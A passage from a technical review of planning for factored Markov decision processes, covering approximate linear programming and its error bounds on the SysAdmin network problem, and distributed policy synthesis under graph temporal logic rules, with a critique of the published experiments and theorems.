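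The policy itself also has to be short. Guestrin and colleagues assume that each action changes the transition tables of only a few variables compared with a default action such as "do nothing". The advantage of an action over the default then depends on few variables, and the policy becomes a decision list: a list of conditions in order of advantage, in which the first condition that fits the current state determines the action. Take the original problem, where one administrator reboots at most one machine per step without losing its earnings. If all 30 machines have the same positive weight $w$, the list has four kinds of entry:

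| Machine | Predecessor | Advantage of rebooting the machine, as a multiple of $\gamma w$ |
|---|---|---|
| failed | failed | 0.976 |
| failed | working | 0.953 |
| working | failed | 0.525 |
| working | working | 0.05 |

The administrator should first look for a failed machine with a failed predecessor, since it is least likely to recover by itself. The list has 120 entries, four for each machine, plus the default. For each entry, the evaluation step builds two sets of factored constraints. It gives states covered by earlier entries a value of minus infinity to exclude them.

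The linear program needs neither the decision list nor the assumption about default actions, and it runs once instead of once per round. These differences matter most for teams, because the policy iteration method has to list every joint action, while the linear program eliminates the agents' actions along with the states.

In the ring of three, which is small enough for either method, max-norm policy iteration also gives each machine a weight of 0.955, but its constant is lower. The lower constant reduces the largest one-step error from 0.43 to 0.22. The policy is the same, because a constant adds the same amount to the value of every action.

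### What the error bounds are worth

The loss of a policy is the difference between the optimal value and the value the policy really earns. The standard bound on this loss uses the Bellman error, which is the largest difference in any state between the two sides of the Bellman equation for $\hat V$:

$$\text{loss}\ \le\ \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\times\text{Bellman error}$$

At a discount factor of 0.95, the multiplier is 38. If max-norm policy iteration converges, the $\phi$ of its last round is the Bellman error, so the bound needs no extra computation. Guestrin and colleagues report that the method converged in all their experiments, but they did not prove that it always does. Without convergence, the bound in their theorem is an accumulated error multiplied by $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 760 at the same discount factor. The accumulated error can be 20 times the error of one round,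 so the overall multiplier is 15,200 in the worst case.

Even the multiplier of 38 can make the bound too loose to be useful. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, no policy can lose more than $20R_{\max}$ at this discount factor, so the bound is informative only if the Bellman error is below about half of $R_{\max}$. In the 30-machine ring, the linear program's solution has a Bellman error of 6.46, so the bound permits a loss of up to 246 out of a total value of less than 573, although the true loss is zero.

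De Farias and Van Roy (2003), in *The Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*, gave a different kind of guarantee, which compares the program's solution with the best approximation that the basis allows. They state their results for costs. For rewards, the simplest one reads

$$\sum_x\alpha(x)\,\big|V^*(x)-\hat V(x)\big|\ \le\ \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\ \min_w\max_x\Big|V^*(x)-\sum_j w_jh_j(x)\Big|$$

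where $\alpha$ is the distribution over states used in the objective and the basis includes the constant function. The proof takes the best approximation, with error $\varepsilon$ in its worst state, and raises it by a constant until it satisfies every constraint. Raising it by an amount $c$ gains only $(1-\gamma)c$ of room in each constraint, because the next state's value rises too, and the worst violation is $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$. An increase of $\varepsilon(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ is therefore enough, which brings the total error to at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The program's own solution has an average error no larger than that of any other sum that satisfies the constraints, so it is at least as close as the raised one.

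With a discount factor of 0.95, this multiplier is 40. In the ring of three, the best approximation has an error of 0.37, so the bound allows an average error of 15, but the actual average is 2.4. De Farias and Van Roy themselves call the bound very loose. Their main objection is that the error in the worst state is usually huge in large problems, even if the system hardly ever visits that state.

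Their improved bound weights the error in each state by $1/L(x)$, where $L$ is a positive function that is large in undesirable, rarely visited states. The basis has to be able to represent $L$, and for some $\beta<1$ it must satisfy

$$\gamma\max_a\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,a)\,L(x')\ \le\ \beta\,L(x)\quad\text{for every state }x$$

Such an $L$ is called a Lyapunov function, a term from stability theory. The condition limits the expected growth of $L$ in one step. The new multiplier is $2/(1-\beta)$ times the average of $L$ under $\alpha$. A constant $L$ has $\beta=\gamma$ and gives the simple bound again. For networks of waiting lines, de Farias and Van Roy set $L$ to the average number of waiting jobs plus a constant. They show that the terms of the bound then stay below fixed limits however many lines the network has, provided that expected arrivals per line stay bounded and $\alpha$ gives little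 weight to long lines. *A Cost-Shaping LP for Bellman Error Minimization with Performance Guarantees* (de Farias and Van Roy, 2004) proves a bound for long-run average costs without this strong condition.

These results also show that the distribution $\alpha$ matters. In the exact linear program, any positive weights give the same solution, but in the approximate one they determine where the errors go. De Farias and Van Roy also bound the new policy's average loss by $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average error, weighting each state by how often that policy visits it. They therefore recommend weights close to how often a good policy visits each state. Since that policy is unknown in advance, the planner can solve the program several times, updating the weights in between, or guess from the problem's structure which states a good policy would visit.

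The ring also shows how far this bound can be from the actual loss. For three machines, the approximate value is at least 1.80 too high in every state, so the bound on the loss is at least 36, compared with an optimal value of 55. None of these bounds takes into account that a large error does no harm if it is nearly the same in all states.

### Choosing the basis functions

Guestrin and colleagues start with basis functions of single variables and linked pairs, and advise that the basis should also be able to represent the reward. Functions of linked pairs cover influences over one step. Wider functions can cover influences over more steps, but they also widen the backprojections and the tables of the linear program.

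A poor basis shows up as a large Bellman error. A planner can compute this error exactly in a large problem without knowing the optimal value function, because it is a maximum of a sum of small functions over the states. The policy must have a short form such as a decision list, or the agents must be able to choose separately as they do in the ring. Here is how the error changes in the ring of three as the basis grows:

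| Basis functions | Weights | Largest error in value | Bellman error | Bound on the policy's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant only | 1 | 7.39 | 3.00 | 114 |
| plus one indicator per machine | 4 | 2.60 | 0.43 | 16.4 |
| plus one indicator per adjacent pair | 7 | 0.02 | 0.017 | 0.6 |

With only the constant function, every next state looks equally good, so the agents are indifferent to rebooting a failed machine. Single-machine indicators are enough to produce the optimal policy, but the bound does not prove that it is optimal. With pair indicators, the bound is about 1 percent of the optimal value. This example is unusually easy for pairs because seven weights represent the values of only eight states. In a longer ring, a failure can affect machines that share no basis function.

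Variable elimination also finds the state with the largest Bellman error. Guestrin and colleagues suggest using this information to add basis functions that correct the errors at the worst states, but leave the method for future work. They also suggest running a few steps of a decision-tree planner and turning the variables in its leaves into basis functions.

### Experiments with a single administrator

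Guestrin and colleagues tested both algorithms on the original SysAdmin problem, with one administrator, a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 1 for each working machine. In the ring, the reward for one machine was 2 to break the symmetry. The networks included stars, rings in one or both directions, and rings of rings, in which each machine of an inner ring also belongs to an outer one. The programs ran in Matlab with a commercial linear-programming solver on a 359 MHz workstation.

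The running time of max-norm policy iteration grew polynomially with the number of machines $n$, while the number of states grew exponentially. For the one-way ring, the running time grew roughly as $(n|A|)^{1.5}$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The administrator has $n+1$ actions, so this is close to $n^3$. The two-way ring was the slowest network because some of its tables covered five variables.

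To measure the quality of the solutions, Guestrin and colleagues needed the true optimum, which they could compute only for networks of up to ten machines:

| Network | Basis functions | Method | Error in value | Policy's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| star, one server and up to six clients | single machines | max-norm policy iteration | 12 percent | none |
| one-way ring, eight machines | adjacent pairs | max-norm policy iteration | 10 percent | 6 percent |
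| one-way ring, eight machines | adjacent pairs | least-squares policy iteration | 12 percent | 9 percent |

The policies were better than the value functions in every case, as in the ring of three. A loss of 6 percent on eight machines is still substantial. A single administrator's best choice can depend on the status of every machine, and sums over adjacent pairs cannot fully represent this dependence.

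For larger networks, the authors could report only the Bellman error, which grew very slowly with the number of states. They also found that the decision lists stayed short, growing roughly in proportion to the number of machines. In a network with a central server, the policy was to repair the server if it was faulty and otherwise to repair any other faulty machine.

A second experiment compared the two algorithms on one-way rings of up to 32 machines, which have more than four billion states. With single-machine basis functions, policy iteration gave slightly better policies at some sizes but was much slower. Even with basis functions over three consecutive machines, the linear program was faster than policy iteration with single-machine functions, and its policies were much better. Adding basis functions to the linear program therefore helped more than switching to policy iteration, despite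 policy iteration's stronger guarantee.

### Experiments with many agents

The multi-agent version of SysAdmin has over $10^{28}$ joint states for 30 agents, and each finished process earns a reward of 1. Guestrin and colleagues used two bases. The smaller one had an indicator for each value of each machine's status and load, and the larger one added indicators for the joint status of neighbouring machines. In a ring of 30 machines, this addition raises the number of weights from 180 to 450.

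For each type of network and basis, the running time grew linearly with the number of agents. This matches the theory, since adding machines to a ring or a star makes the program longer without making its tables larger. With one administrator, the growth was roughly cubic, because each additional machine adds an action that needs its own full set of constraints.

Only the single-machine functions could be used on the ring of rings, because the pair functions made the induced width too large for the linear program. Each backprojection of a pair function covers the states of both machines, the states of all their predecessors and two actions. In a simple one-way ring such a table has 108 entries, but the cycles in the ring of rings interlock, and this is where the induced width became too large. The transition tables are as small there as in other networks with few neighbours, so the limit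 comes from the planning method and not from the model.

They compared their policies with two methods by Schneider and colleagues in which each agent learns independently from experience. In "distributed reward" the agents share rewards with their neighbours, and in "distributed value function" they share value estimates. Each method had 10,000 learning steps, and each agent observed only the status and load of its own machine. On both the star and the ring of rings, the linear program's policies with single-machine functions earned significantly more than either method. On the star, pair functions raised the value further but required the agents to communicate while acting.

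Guestrin and colleagues consider the comparison with the single-machine functions fair because in that case none of the agents communicate while acting. The linear program still had two advantages. It was given all the transition tables, while the other methods had to learn from a limited number of trials, and its agents could take their neighbours' status into account. The experiment is therefore good evidence that planning with a known factored model beats these forms of independent learning, but weaker evidence about how much of the gain comes from the factored value function.

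The paper also describes its results as near optimal. The optimum for such large problems is unknown, so the paper compares its policies with an upper bound, the value the machines would earn if failures never spread. A policy close to this bound must also be close to the optimum. The paper calls the bound loose, because in its model a dead neighbour raises a machine's chance of dying by about 50 percent. In the simplified ring of three, the same calculation gives 57.28, only 3.4 percent above the true optimum, so the bound would be useful for judging policies there.

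## How can each agent's policy be computed separately when the task is a rule to satisfy?

The planning methods for the ring all maximise total reward, which is the same whether a machine fails for two steps in a row or for two separate steps. If users only notice outages longer than one step, the operator needs a rule, such as "machine 5 never fails two steps in a row", and a probability with which the rule must hold.

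*Policy Synthesis for Factored MDPs with Graph Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cubuktepe, Xu and Topcu, 2020) presents a method for tasks given as graph temporal logic rules. It maximises total reward subject to chosen agents satisfying their rules with probability at least $\lambda$, and it splits the computation into one small problem per agent. *Distributed Policy Synthesis of Multi-Agent Systems with Graph Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cubuktepe, Xu and Topcu, 2020) later added a faster version for agents that do not affect one another's transitions.

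Rewards that depend only on the current state and action cannot, in general, express such tasks, though both papers make this claim about all reward functions. If the state also records whether the rule is still intact, a reward of 1 for ending with it intact is enough, because its expected value is the probability of keeping the rule. The method relies on such a record. A single reward still cannot fix the level $\lambda$ in advance, so a planner using one would have to try different weights for the rule until the probability met that level.

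### Graph temporal logic

Rules about time are usually written in linear temporal logic, which combines statements about the current step with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". *Graph Temporal Logic Inference for Classification and Identification* (Xu, Nettekoven and colleagues, 2019) extended it to graphs to find patterns in measurements, such as how 3D-printed parts cool or how a swarm of robots moves. In graph temporal logic, every agent is a node whose label changes over time, edges can have labels such as distances, and formulas can count neighbours.

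One formula that Cubuktepe and colleagues use concerns police patrols. Let $c$ mean "this officer is at the critical intersection". With a limit of 20 steps, the rule is

$$\Box_{[0,20]}\,\Diamond_{\le 3}\,\big(c\ \vee\ \exists^1\!\bigcirc c\big)$$

The formula means that at every step from 0 to 20, this officer or at least one neighbouring officer will be at the critical intersection within three steps. The box means "always", the diamond "eventually", $\vee$ "or", and $\exists^1\!\bigcirc$ "at least one neighbour". Replacing the 1 with a larger number requires more neighbours, and a condition on the edges can restrict which neighbours count, for example to those within distance four.

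Linear temporal logic can express the same rule by naming every neighbour, as the later paper acknowledges, but the formulas become long. Writing "at least three of 30 neighbours" this way would mean listing all 4,060 groups of three.

### From a formula to an automaton

To check a rule step by step, the planner needs to store only a little information about the past. A finite automaton does this with a small set of states, changing state as it reads each step's labels. Cubuktepe and colleagues interpret the patrol rule as one visit in every three steps, for which four states are enough: just visited, one missed step, two missed steps, and broken. A visit returns the automaton to the first state from either of the next two, and a third missed step moves it to "broken", which it never leaves.

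The method works only with rules that can be decided in a finite number of steps. The patrol rule needs 23 steps, because the last window of three begins at step 20.

The next stage combines the automaton with the MDP into a model called the product, in which each state pairs the agents' states with the automaton's state. The agents' transition probabilities stay the same, and the automaton's next state follows from the labels. The probability of keeping the rule is then the probability of ending in a state where the automaton is not broken, so a condition on the whole history becomes a condition on the final state.

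### Occupancy measures

Cubuktepe and colleagues build on the dual of the exact linear program. Instead of one value per state, it has one unknown $o(s,a,t)$ for every state, action and step. This is the probability that the system is in state $s$ at step $t$ and the agent takes action $a$ there. Summed over time, it is the occupancy measure, the expected number of times the policy takes $a$ in $s$. The program is

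$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_{s,a,t}o(s,a,t)\,R(s,a)$$
$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a o(s,a,t+1)=\sum_{s',a}P(s\mid s',a)\,o(s',a,t),\qquad \sum_{s\ \text{intact}}o(s,T)\ \ge\ \lambda$$

and all probability starts in the initial state. The first constraint is the flow constraint. It requires the probability of being in a state to equal the probability that flowed into it from the step before. The second is the rule. It is easy to add here because the probability of keeping the rule is a sum of unknowns.

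Take a single machine that works now, has no neighbours, and must still work at each of the next three steps with probability at least 0.9. Running it earns 1 and risks failure with probability 0.05, while rebooting it earns nothing and is safe. Without the rule the agent would always run a working machine, which earns 2.90 over three steps but keeps the rule with probability only 0.857. The linear program has several equally good solutions, including this one:

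| Step | Rule intact and agent runs the machine | Rule intact and agent reboots | Chance of running it, if the rule is intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.8525 | 0.055 |

The entries for running add up to 2, and each unit of that total adds a 0.05 risk of failure, so the rule breaks with probability 0.1, the maximum allowed. The expected reward of 2.05 includes 0.05 from the case where the machine fails at step 1, the agent reboots it, and it runs again at step 2 with the rule already broken.

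The last column shows how to recover the policy. The probability of taking an action in a state is that action's occupancy divided by the state's total occupancy, here $0.05/0.9025\approx0.055$. The optimal policy therefore randomises at step 2. A deterministic policy that meets the requirement earns at most 2.00.

The formula is undefined for states that the policy never visits. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) allows any action there, since the system cannot reach them. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) shows that, for a fixed number of steps, a solution within $\varepsilon$ of the program's optimum yields a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, whatever that policy does in unvisited states. The solution therefore depends on the starting state. If the real system reaches a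 state that the model rules out, the program does not specify which action to take.

### One table per neighbourhood

For a team, the program above has one unknown for every pair of joint state and joint action, which is the exponential growth that factored models are meant to avoid. Cubuktepe and colleagues replace the joint occupancy table with one table per agent, covering only the states and actions of that agent's neighbourhood. In the ring, agent 5's table $o_5$ covers machines 4 and 5 and has 16 entries per step and automaton state. Thirty machines need 480 such entries in total, compared with $2^{60}$ for the joint table.

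Each table has its own flow constraints and its own rule constraint. Neighbouring tables overlap, however, and could contradict each other. Agent 5's table might have machine 5 working 90 percent of the time while agent 6's table has it working 70 percent of the time. The program therefore requires overlapping tables to agree on what they share. For machine 5, this means that for every state $x_5$ and action $a_5$

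$$\sum_{x_4,a_4}o_5(x_4,x_5,a_4,a_5)=\sum_{x_6,a_6}o_6(x_5,x_6,a_5,a_6)$$

Both sides give the probability that machine 5 is in state $x_5$ and its agent takes action $a_5$. The left side sums over machine 4's possible states and its agent's possible actions, and the right side does the same for machine 6.

The flow constraint for machines 4 and 5 needs machine 4's next state, which also depends on machine 3. Cubuktepe and colleagues simplify this by defining each neighbourhood's transitions as a function of that neighbourhood alone. This does not by itself guarantee that policies computed this way are jointly achievable.

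The size of a table depends on the neighbourhood, not on the number of agents. If a crop field has four neighbours, and each field has three states and two actions, the field and its neighbours together have $3^5=243$ joint states and $2^5=32$ joint actions. This gives 7,776 variables per field, time step and automaton state. By comparison, a hundred such fields have $3^{100}\approx5\times10^{47}$ joint states. Neighbourhoods must still stay small, because with eight neighbours the table has about 10 million entries.

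The automaton multiplies these figures. In the crop-field experiment, a field must not be infected two years in a row or have two infected neighbours three years in a row. The automaton needs six states besides "broken" to count both kinds of run, so each field has 46,656 variables per time step.

### Policies that use only an agent's own state

The later method shrinks the tables by having each agent choose actions based only on its own state. It requires transition independence, which the ring lacks, and each agent's reward may depend only on its own state and action. The agents then interact only through their rules. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also assume transition independence and note that most simulated environments for multi-agent learning satisfy it, with collisions and teamwork appearing in the rewards.

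Each agent now has two tables. The smaller one covers the agent's own states and actions and must satisfy the flow constraints. The larger one covers the joint states of its neighbourhood, without actions, and is used to check the rule. Further constraints require an agent's two tables to agree with each other, and the large tables of neighbouring agents to agree where they overlap.

Leaving out the joint actions greatly reduces the number of variables. For a robot with three neighbours, 25 possible locations and, say, five possible moves, the older method needs $25^4\times5^4\approx244$ million variables per time step and automaton state, while the newer one needs about 391,000. The number still grows exponentially with the number of neighbours because the larger table still covers joint states.

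With separate policies, agents can't react to one another. If an officer's policy does not depend on a colleague's position, the officer cannot step in when the colleague is late. Cubuktepe and colleagues point out that this restriction can lower the reward.

### Splitting the program between agents

A standard solver can handle all the tables together, but its running time typically grows with the cube of the number of agents. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) instead lets every agent solve its own part repeatedly while penalties push the parts towards agreement.

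Let $o_i$ be agent $i$'s table and $f_i(o_i)$ the negative of its reward, with an infinite penalty for breaking its own flow or rule constraints. The agreement constraints are the only ones that involve several agents, and one can write them together as $\sum_i B_io_i=0$. The basic form of ADMM need not converge with more than two agents, so Cubuktepe and colleagues use a version that gives each agent a target $z_i$ for $B_io_i$ and requires the targets to sum to zero. With $M$ agents, a round has three steps:

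$$z_i\leftarrow\Big(B_io_i-\frac{\kappa_i}{\beta}\Big)-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big(B_jo_j-\frac{\kappa_j}{\beta}\Big)$$
$$o_i\leftarrow\arg\min_{o_i}\ f_i(o_i)+\frac{\beta}{2}\Big\|B_io_i-z_i-\frac{\kappa_i}{\beta}\Big\|^2$$
$$\kappa_i\leftarrow\kappa_i-\beta\,(B_io_i-z_i)$$

The first step sets the targets by dividing the total disagreement equally among the agents. In the second step, each agent optimises its own table, with a penalty for missing its target. The third step updates the multipliers $\kappa_i$, which penalise deviations from the target and rise as long as an agent keeps missing it.

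Suppose two agents' tables give the shared machine a 0.9 and a 0.7 probability of working. The first round sets a target of 0.8 for both. If their own rewards lead them to settle at 0.85 and 0.78 instead, the Lagrange multipliers effectively change the first agent's target to 0.78 and the second's to 0.85 in the next round. This pulls each agent past the midpoint of 0.815.

The constant $\beta$ controls how heavily disagreement counts against reward. On the crop fields, Cubuktepe and colleagues ran 500 rounds with several values. With $\beta=100$, the remaining disagreement fell to about $10^{-4}$, but the measure of distance from the optimum only fell to $10^{-2}$. With $\beta=1$, both were about $10^{-3}$.

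### Crop fields

The crop experiment has 100 fields, each with four neighbours. A field is healthy, lightly infected or heavily infected, and each year it is either cultivated or left fallow. A healthy cultivated field yields 10, a heavily infected one 2 and a fallow one 1. The infection of a cultivated field gets worse with probability

$$0.1+0.9\,\big(1-(1-p)^{m}\big)$$

where $m$ is the number of infected neighbours and $p$ the chance that one of them passes on the disease. A fallow field recovers with probability $\xi$. Half the fields are critical and must satisfy the rule about repeated infections with probability at least $\lambda$. These are the average yields per field:

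| Spread $p$ and recovery $\xi$ | $\lambda=0.9$ | $\lambda=0.8$ | $\lambda=0.7$ | $\lambda=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both 0.1 | 3.61 | 4.15 | 4.57 | 5.05 |
| both 0.2 | 4.92 | 5.81 | 6.71 | 7.13 |
| both 0.5 | 7.05 | 8.12 | 8.38 | 8.43 |
| both 0.8 | 8.60 | 8.95 | 8.99 | 9.00 |

Raising $\lambda$ from 0.6 to 0.9 reduces the yield by 29 percent in the first row and 4 percent in the last. When recovery is slow, an infected field will probably still be infected a year later and break the rule, so the safest way to meet a strict requirement is to leave healthy fields fallow. The experiment changed $p$ and $\xi$ together, so the table does not show their separate effects.

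The highest yields seem too high for real fields to earn under these policies. A field whose neighbours never infect it catches the disease with probability 0.1 in each cultivated year, so it yields 10 a year for ten years on average. With $\xi=0.8$ it then lies fallow for 1.25 years on average, yielding 1 a year. Its long-run average is $(100+1.25)/11.25=9.0$, and no policy does better. The table lists 9.00 for fields where a single infected neighbour raises the yearly risk from 0.1 to 0.82. The listed yields are therefore probably the linear program's objective, and the real average under the computed policies should be lower. Neither paper describes a simulation of the fields.

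The papers compare the running time of the distributed method with that of solving the whole linear program at once, and the first paper tests up to 1,000 fields. With few fields, the distributed method was slower because it repeatedly solves many small programs. With many fields, it was faster, and its running time grew linearly while the centralised method's grew faster than linearly. The later paper also tests a mixed-integer formulation, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. This common approach to rules with time limits was slower than both other methods.

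The first paper's chart of running times ends at 400 but has no unit on its axis. The missing unit doesn't affect the growth rates, but minutes would fit better than seconds. A thousand fields and 500 rounds make 500,000 small programs, so if the unit is seconds, each took less than a millisecond, which is hard to believe for programs with thousands of variables.

### Search robots and police officers

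Infection spreads between crop fields, so the method that uses only an agent's own state cannot handle them. The later paper tests this method on 50 simulated robots that search a collapsed building divided into 25 areas. Each robot has three neighbours and earns rewards for time spent in critical, red areas. Synthesis with $\lambda=0.95$ took 684 seconds on a laptop, while the method with neighbourhood policies ran out of memory.

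The robots' rule requires that whenever a robot is in a red area, within two steps at least three of its neighbours are in green areas and at least three in blue ones. All the robots start in red areas, so the rule applies to all of them from the outset, but a robot with only three neighbours cannot satisfy it unless an area can count as both green and blue. Either the formula or the number of neighbours is probably a misprint. The running time is good evidence that the method can handle a problem of this size, but the experiment gives little evidence about how well the robots coordinated.

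The police example has 15 officers in San Francisco, each responsible for nine of 35 intersections. An officer's reward for monitoring an intersection is the number of crimes recorded there in October 2018, and the patrol rule protects critical intersections that officers would neglect if they followed only this reward. With $\lambda=0.9$ and 500 rounds, synthesis took 164.3 seconds for neighbourhood policies in the first paper and 4.1 seconds for policies that depend only on an officer's own state in the later one. The later paper used a faster laptop, which explains only a small part of the difference. In a direct comparison that varied the number of intersections per officer, the new method was about two orders of magnitude faster on average. It also solved a 100-intersection problem faster than the old method solved a 25-intersection one.

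The neighbourhood policies earned 1.13 percent more on average. This small gap is encouraging, but in this problem officers move independently and collect separate rewards, so knowing a neighbour's position helps only with satisfying the rule. The average also includes only cases small enough for the older method to handle.

Wang, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2026) found a larger loss in a different kind of comparison. In *Efficient control of multi-agent robust MDPs through tensor trees*, they tested a parking task in which a car's two coordinates act as two agents. Methods that chose each input from both coordinates could guarantee success with probability up to 0.82, compared with at most 0.65 when each input was chosen from only one coordinate.

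### Is the running time linear in the number of agents?

Cubuktepe and colleagues state that their algorithm runs in time linear in the number of agents. In each round, every agent solves one program whose size depends only on its neighbourhood, so the work per round is proportional to the number of agents. With a processor for every agent, these programs could run at the same time. But the total time also depends on the number of rounds, and the algorithm stops after a fixed maximum even if the tables still disagree. The published running times are for 500 rounds whatever the number of agents, so they were almost certain to grow linearly.

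The cited theory guarantees that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ rounds, but it doesn't establish how the constant factor depends on the number of agents. The algorithm's first step suggests that this dependence can matter, because the step divides every disagreement by $M$, even if only two agents are involved.

Suppose two of $M$ agents disagree by 0.2 about a shared machine, and neither prefers one value to another. With $M=2$, the first round removes the disagreement, but with $M=100$ it moves each agent by only 0.002. The prices then build up, and the gap swings back and forth around zero, shrinking by a factor of $\sqrt{1-2/M}$ per round. After 500 rounds, the swings are down to about 0.001 with 100 agents but are still 0.12 with 1,000. The number of rounds needed to reach a fixed accuracy therefore grows in proportion to $M$, and the total work in proportion to $M^2$.

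The rewards and constraints in real problems may speed up or slow down agreement, and the program used in the experiments may differ from the printed algorithm. An easy remedy is to divide each disagreement only among the agents that share it. This would also remove the sum over all agents, which otherwise requires every agent to exchange data in every round. Cubuktepe and colleagues report the remaining disagreement for the crop problem but not how it changes as fields are added, so their experiments do not establish that the time to reach a fixed accuracy grows linearly.

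The experiments also don't cover the later paper's full claimed range of hundreds of agents with hundreds of states each. The runs with hundreds of agents used fields with three states each, and the runs with large state spaces used 15 officers.

### Newer methods

Scalability is still the main challenge in planning for robot teams that must satisfy temporal rules, according to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026). Most recent methods either assume that agents move independently and give strong guarantees about rules that link them, or allow agents to affect each other's movements and split the rule into local promises.

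Wang and colleagues take the first approach. Their method lists the automaton's accepting runs, which are the ways it can reach success. In each run, every agent has to do its own part at each step. Because the agents move independently and choose their inputs separately, the probability of a run is a product of one number per agent, and the value function is a sum of such products. For eight agents with 1,000 states each, a run needs 8,000 numbers, while the joint table has $10^{24}$ entries. If the transition probabilities are uncertain within known limits, the method calculates a probability of success that holds for all values within them.

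They tested it on two drones that have to reach their zones in a given order. Each drone has two coordinates, which gives four agents:

| Method | Memory | Guaranteed probability of success | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, coarse grid | 2.2 MB | 0.146 | 47 percent |
| Wang and colleagues, fine grid | 87 MB | 0.414 | 45 percent |
| earlier per-agent method, fine grid | 45 MB | 0.072 | 44 percent |
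| joint-state method, 20 cells per agent | 17 GB | 0.027 | 56 percent |

The joint-state method had the weakest guarantee but the best success rate in simulation, again perhaps because its policy can react to all four coordinates. The method took almost 47 hours, compared with 130 seconds for the new method on the fine grid. The new method's memory use per accepting run grows linearly with the number of agents, but its weak point is that the number of these runs can grow exponentially with the number of steps if the rule lets the automaton go round in cycles. Wang and colleagues drop unlikely runs to control this, which lowers the guaranteed probability.

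*Compressing Correct-by-Design Synthesis for Stochastic Homogeneous Multi-Agent Systems with Counting LTL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to identical agents and rules about how many of them do something, regardless of which ones. Many agents have the same numbers, so the method stores each distinct set only once. For rules that all agents must satisfy together, memory and running time grew roughly linearly from 3 to 18 agents. Such rules are the easy case because there is only one way for all 18 agents to be in a zone, but 155,382 ways for at least nine of them to be there. The method has to group these combinations to keep its list of runs short.

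Neither of these methods covers the crop fields or the ring of machines, because the agents there affect each other's transitions. A common tool for such networks is the assume-guarantee contract, under which an agent must satisfy its own rule as long as its neighbours behave within stated limits. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) studies agents with linear dynamics whose inputs disturb their neighbours. It divides the agents into coalitions that plan together and looks for the exact condition under which satisfying the local rules also satisfies the global one. Smaller coalitions need less computation but must treat more of their neighbours' inputs as unknown disturbances, so their plans are more cautious.

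Kalagarla, Low and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, use contracts with MDPs and try to avoid the excessive caution of assuming the worst about every neighbour. Agents can also communicate while they act. In *Conformal Data-driven Control of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems under Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), the shared rule combines parts that each involve one small group of agents. At every step, the agents in a group measure their states, exchange their current plans and then update those plans.

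## Do separately computed policies fit together?

Cubuktepe and colleagues state a theorem that an optimal solution to the neighbourhood linear program gives every agent a policy that satisfies the agent's rule and maximises the expected reward. In their proof, they treat each neighbourhood as a separate MDP, where the flow constraints describe the occupancy measure of a policy. The agreement constraints give overlapping neighbourhoods the same occupancy for the agents they share, and Cubuktepe and colleagues conclude that the policies are consistent and optimal. Their earlier paper has the same constraints but no such theorem.

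Both steps of the argument can fail. The worked examples below without a cited source are new checks of the printed constraints, not results from either paper.

### Neighbours of neighbours

In an MDP, the current state and action must determine the probabilities of the next state. Suppose a crop field A and its four neighbours are all healthy and under cultivation, and the spread parameter is 0.2. Every field that could infect A is in this group, so A's chance of infection is 0.1. Its neighbour B has three further neighbours outside the group. If they are healthy, B's chance of infection is also 0.1, but if all three are infected it is $0.1+0.9\,(1-0.8^3)\approx0.54$. The five fields are in the same state in both cases, so no transition table over these five can give B's chance of infection correctly in both.

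Averaging over the outside fields does not solve the problem, because the right average depends on their policies and on the past. For example, an infection in B last year makes it more likely that B's outside neighbours are infected now, even if B has recovered. A planner underestimates the disease if it assumes that the outside fields are healthy and overestimates it if it assumes that they are infected, so the value of the program can be too high or too low.

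In *Distributed Planning in Hierarchical Factored MDPs*, Guestrin and Gordon (2013) avoid this problem by dividing each subsystem's variables into internal and external ones. Each subsystem's model covers changes in only its internal variables, and the external ones are inputs that other parts of the system determine. For the crop fields, A's table would still cover five fields, but its flow constraint would apply only to A's next state. Every real behaviour of the hundred fields satisfies this weaker constraint, so the program's value is at least that of the best policy.

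In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) use a linear program of this kind for factored MDPs in which a single action influences all the variables. They prove that the program's value is an upper bound on the best expected reward, but they do not claim that the bound is exact.

The weaker constraint is not enough for the crop rule, which also counts infected neighbours. The automaton has to read the next states of all five fields, and on a grid those depend on the current states of 13 fields. A table over 13 fields and the five relevant actions has $3^{13}\times2^5\approx51$ million entries per step and automaton state, compared with 7,776 for the original table. Even then, the current states of the 13 fields are not enough to predict the next states of the outer ones.

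If neighbours influence each other, the neighbourhoods are all closed only if the agents form separate groups whose members are all neighbours of each other. Each neighbourhood is then a whole group, and the program solves every group exactly. The neighbourhoods are also all closed under transition independence, which the method with own-state policies assumes.

### Five agents in a ring

Even with closed neighbourhoods, the tables may not describe any possible joint behaviour. Suppose five agents in a ring each choose 0 or 1, and each adjacent pair earns 1 if its choices differ. An agent's next state is its own choice, so no agent affects another's state and the example meets all the theorem's assumptions.

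Each neighbourhood consists of an agent and its two neighbours. Let every table give probability one half to the pattern 0, 1, 0 and one half to 1, 0, 1. Adjacent neighbourhoods share two agents, and both tables give these two the values 0, 1 with probability one half and 1, 0 with probability one half. When two neighbourhoods share one agent, both tables give it each value with probability one half. All the constraints hold, the two agents in each of the five pairs differ with probability 1, and the program returns a total of 5.

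No team can earn 5. The choice has to change an even number of times around the ring to return to its starting value, so at most four of the five pairs can differ. If every agent draws its choice from its own table, the choices are independent and the team earns only 2.5 on average.

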